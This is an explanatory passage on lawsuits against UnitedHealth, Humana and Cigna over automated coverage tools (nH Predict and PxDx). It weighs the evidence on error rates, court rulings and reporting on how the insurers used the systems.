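The suits against health insurers are mainly about whether a model replaced the judgment the insurer had promised. In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. It does this by comparing the patient with millions of earlier ones. The families allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the estimated period ended, over doctors' objections. One family says it paid about $150,000 for a man's care after his coverage ended. UnitedHealth says the tool informs planning and does not make coverage decisions.

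The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that news reports have often repeated. It comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the figure is almost no evidence about the other 99.8%. An estimate based on average length of stay may well be wrong for patients with unusual complications, much as a credit model can misjudge a reliable borrower with little credit history, but the 90% figure doesn't show how often this happens.

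In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families pursue two claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract, whose documents said that clinical staff or physicians would make coverage decisions. He could resolve these claims without deciding how accurate the model is, because letting even a highly accurate model make the decisions would break the contract.

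So far, journalists and the Senate have provided better evidence than the ruling of how UnitedHealth used the tool. Citing internal documents, Ross and Herman (2023) reported on the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. That target left staff little room to review cases independently. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with more automation, but the figures don't show how much was due to nH Predict rather than other policy changes. Humana, another large insurer that used the tool, faces a similar suit in Kentucky.

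A 2023 suit against Cigna in California concerns a much simpler system called PxDx, which checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses for a test or procedure. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), writing for ProPublica, found that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and is not AI. In 2025 a judge let part of the case proceed.

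A patient in the Cigna case could use her medical records to appeal her denial. Proving that a decision was wrong is easier for patients, whose doctors can testify that the treatment was necessary, than for rejected job applicants, who have no equivalent expert to testify that they would have done the job well.
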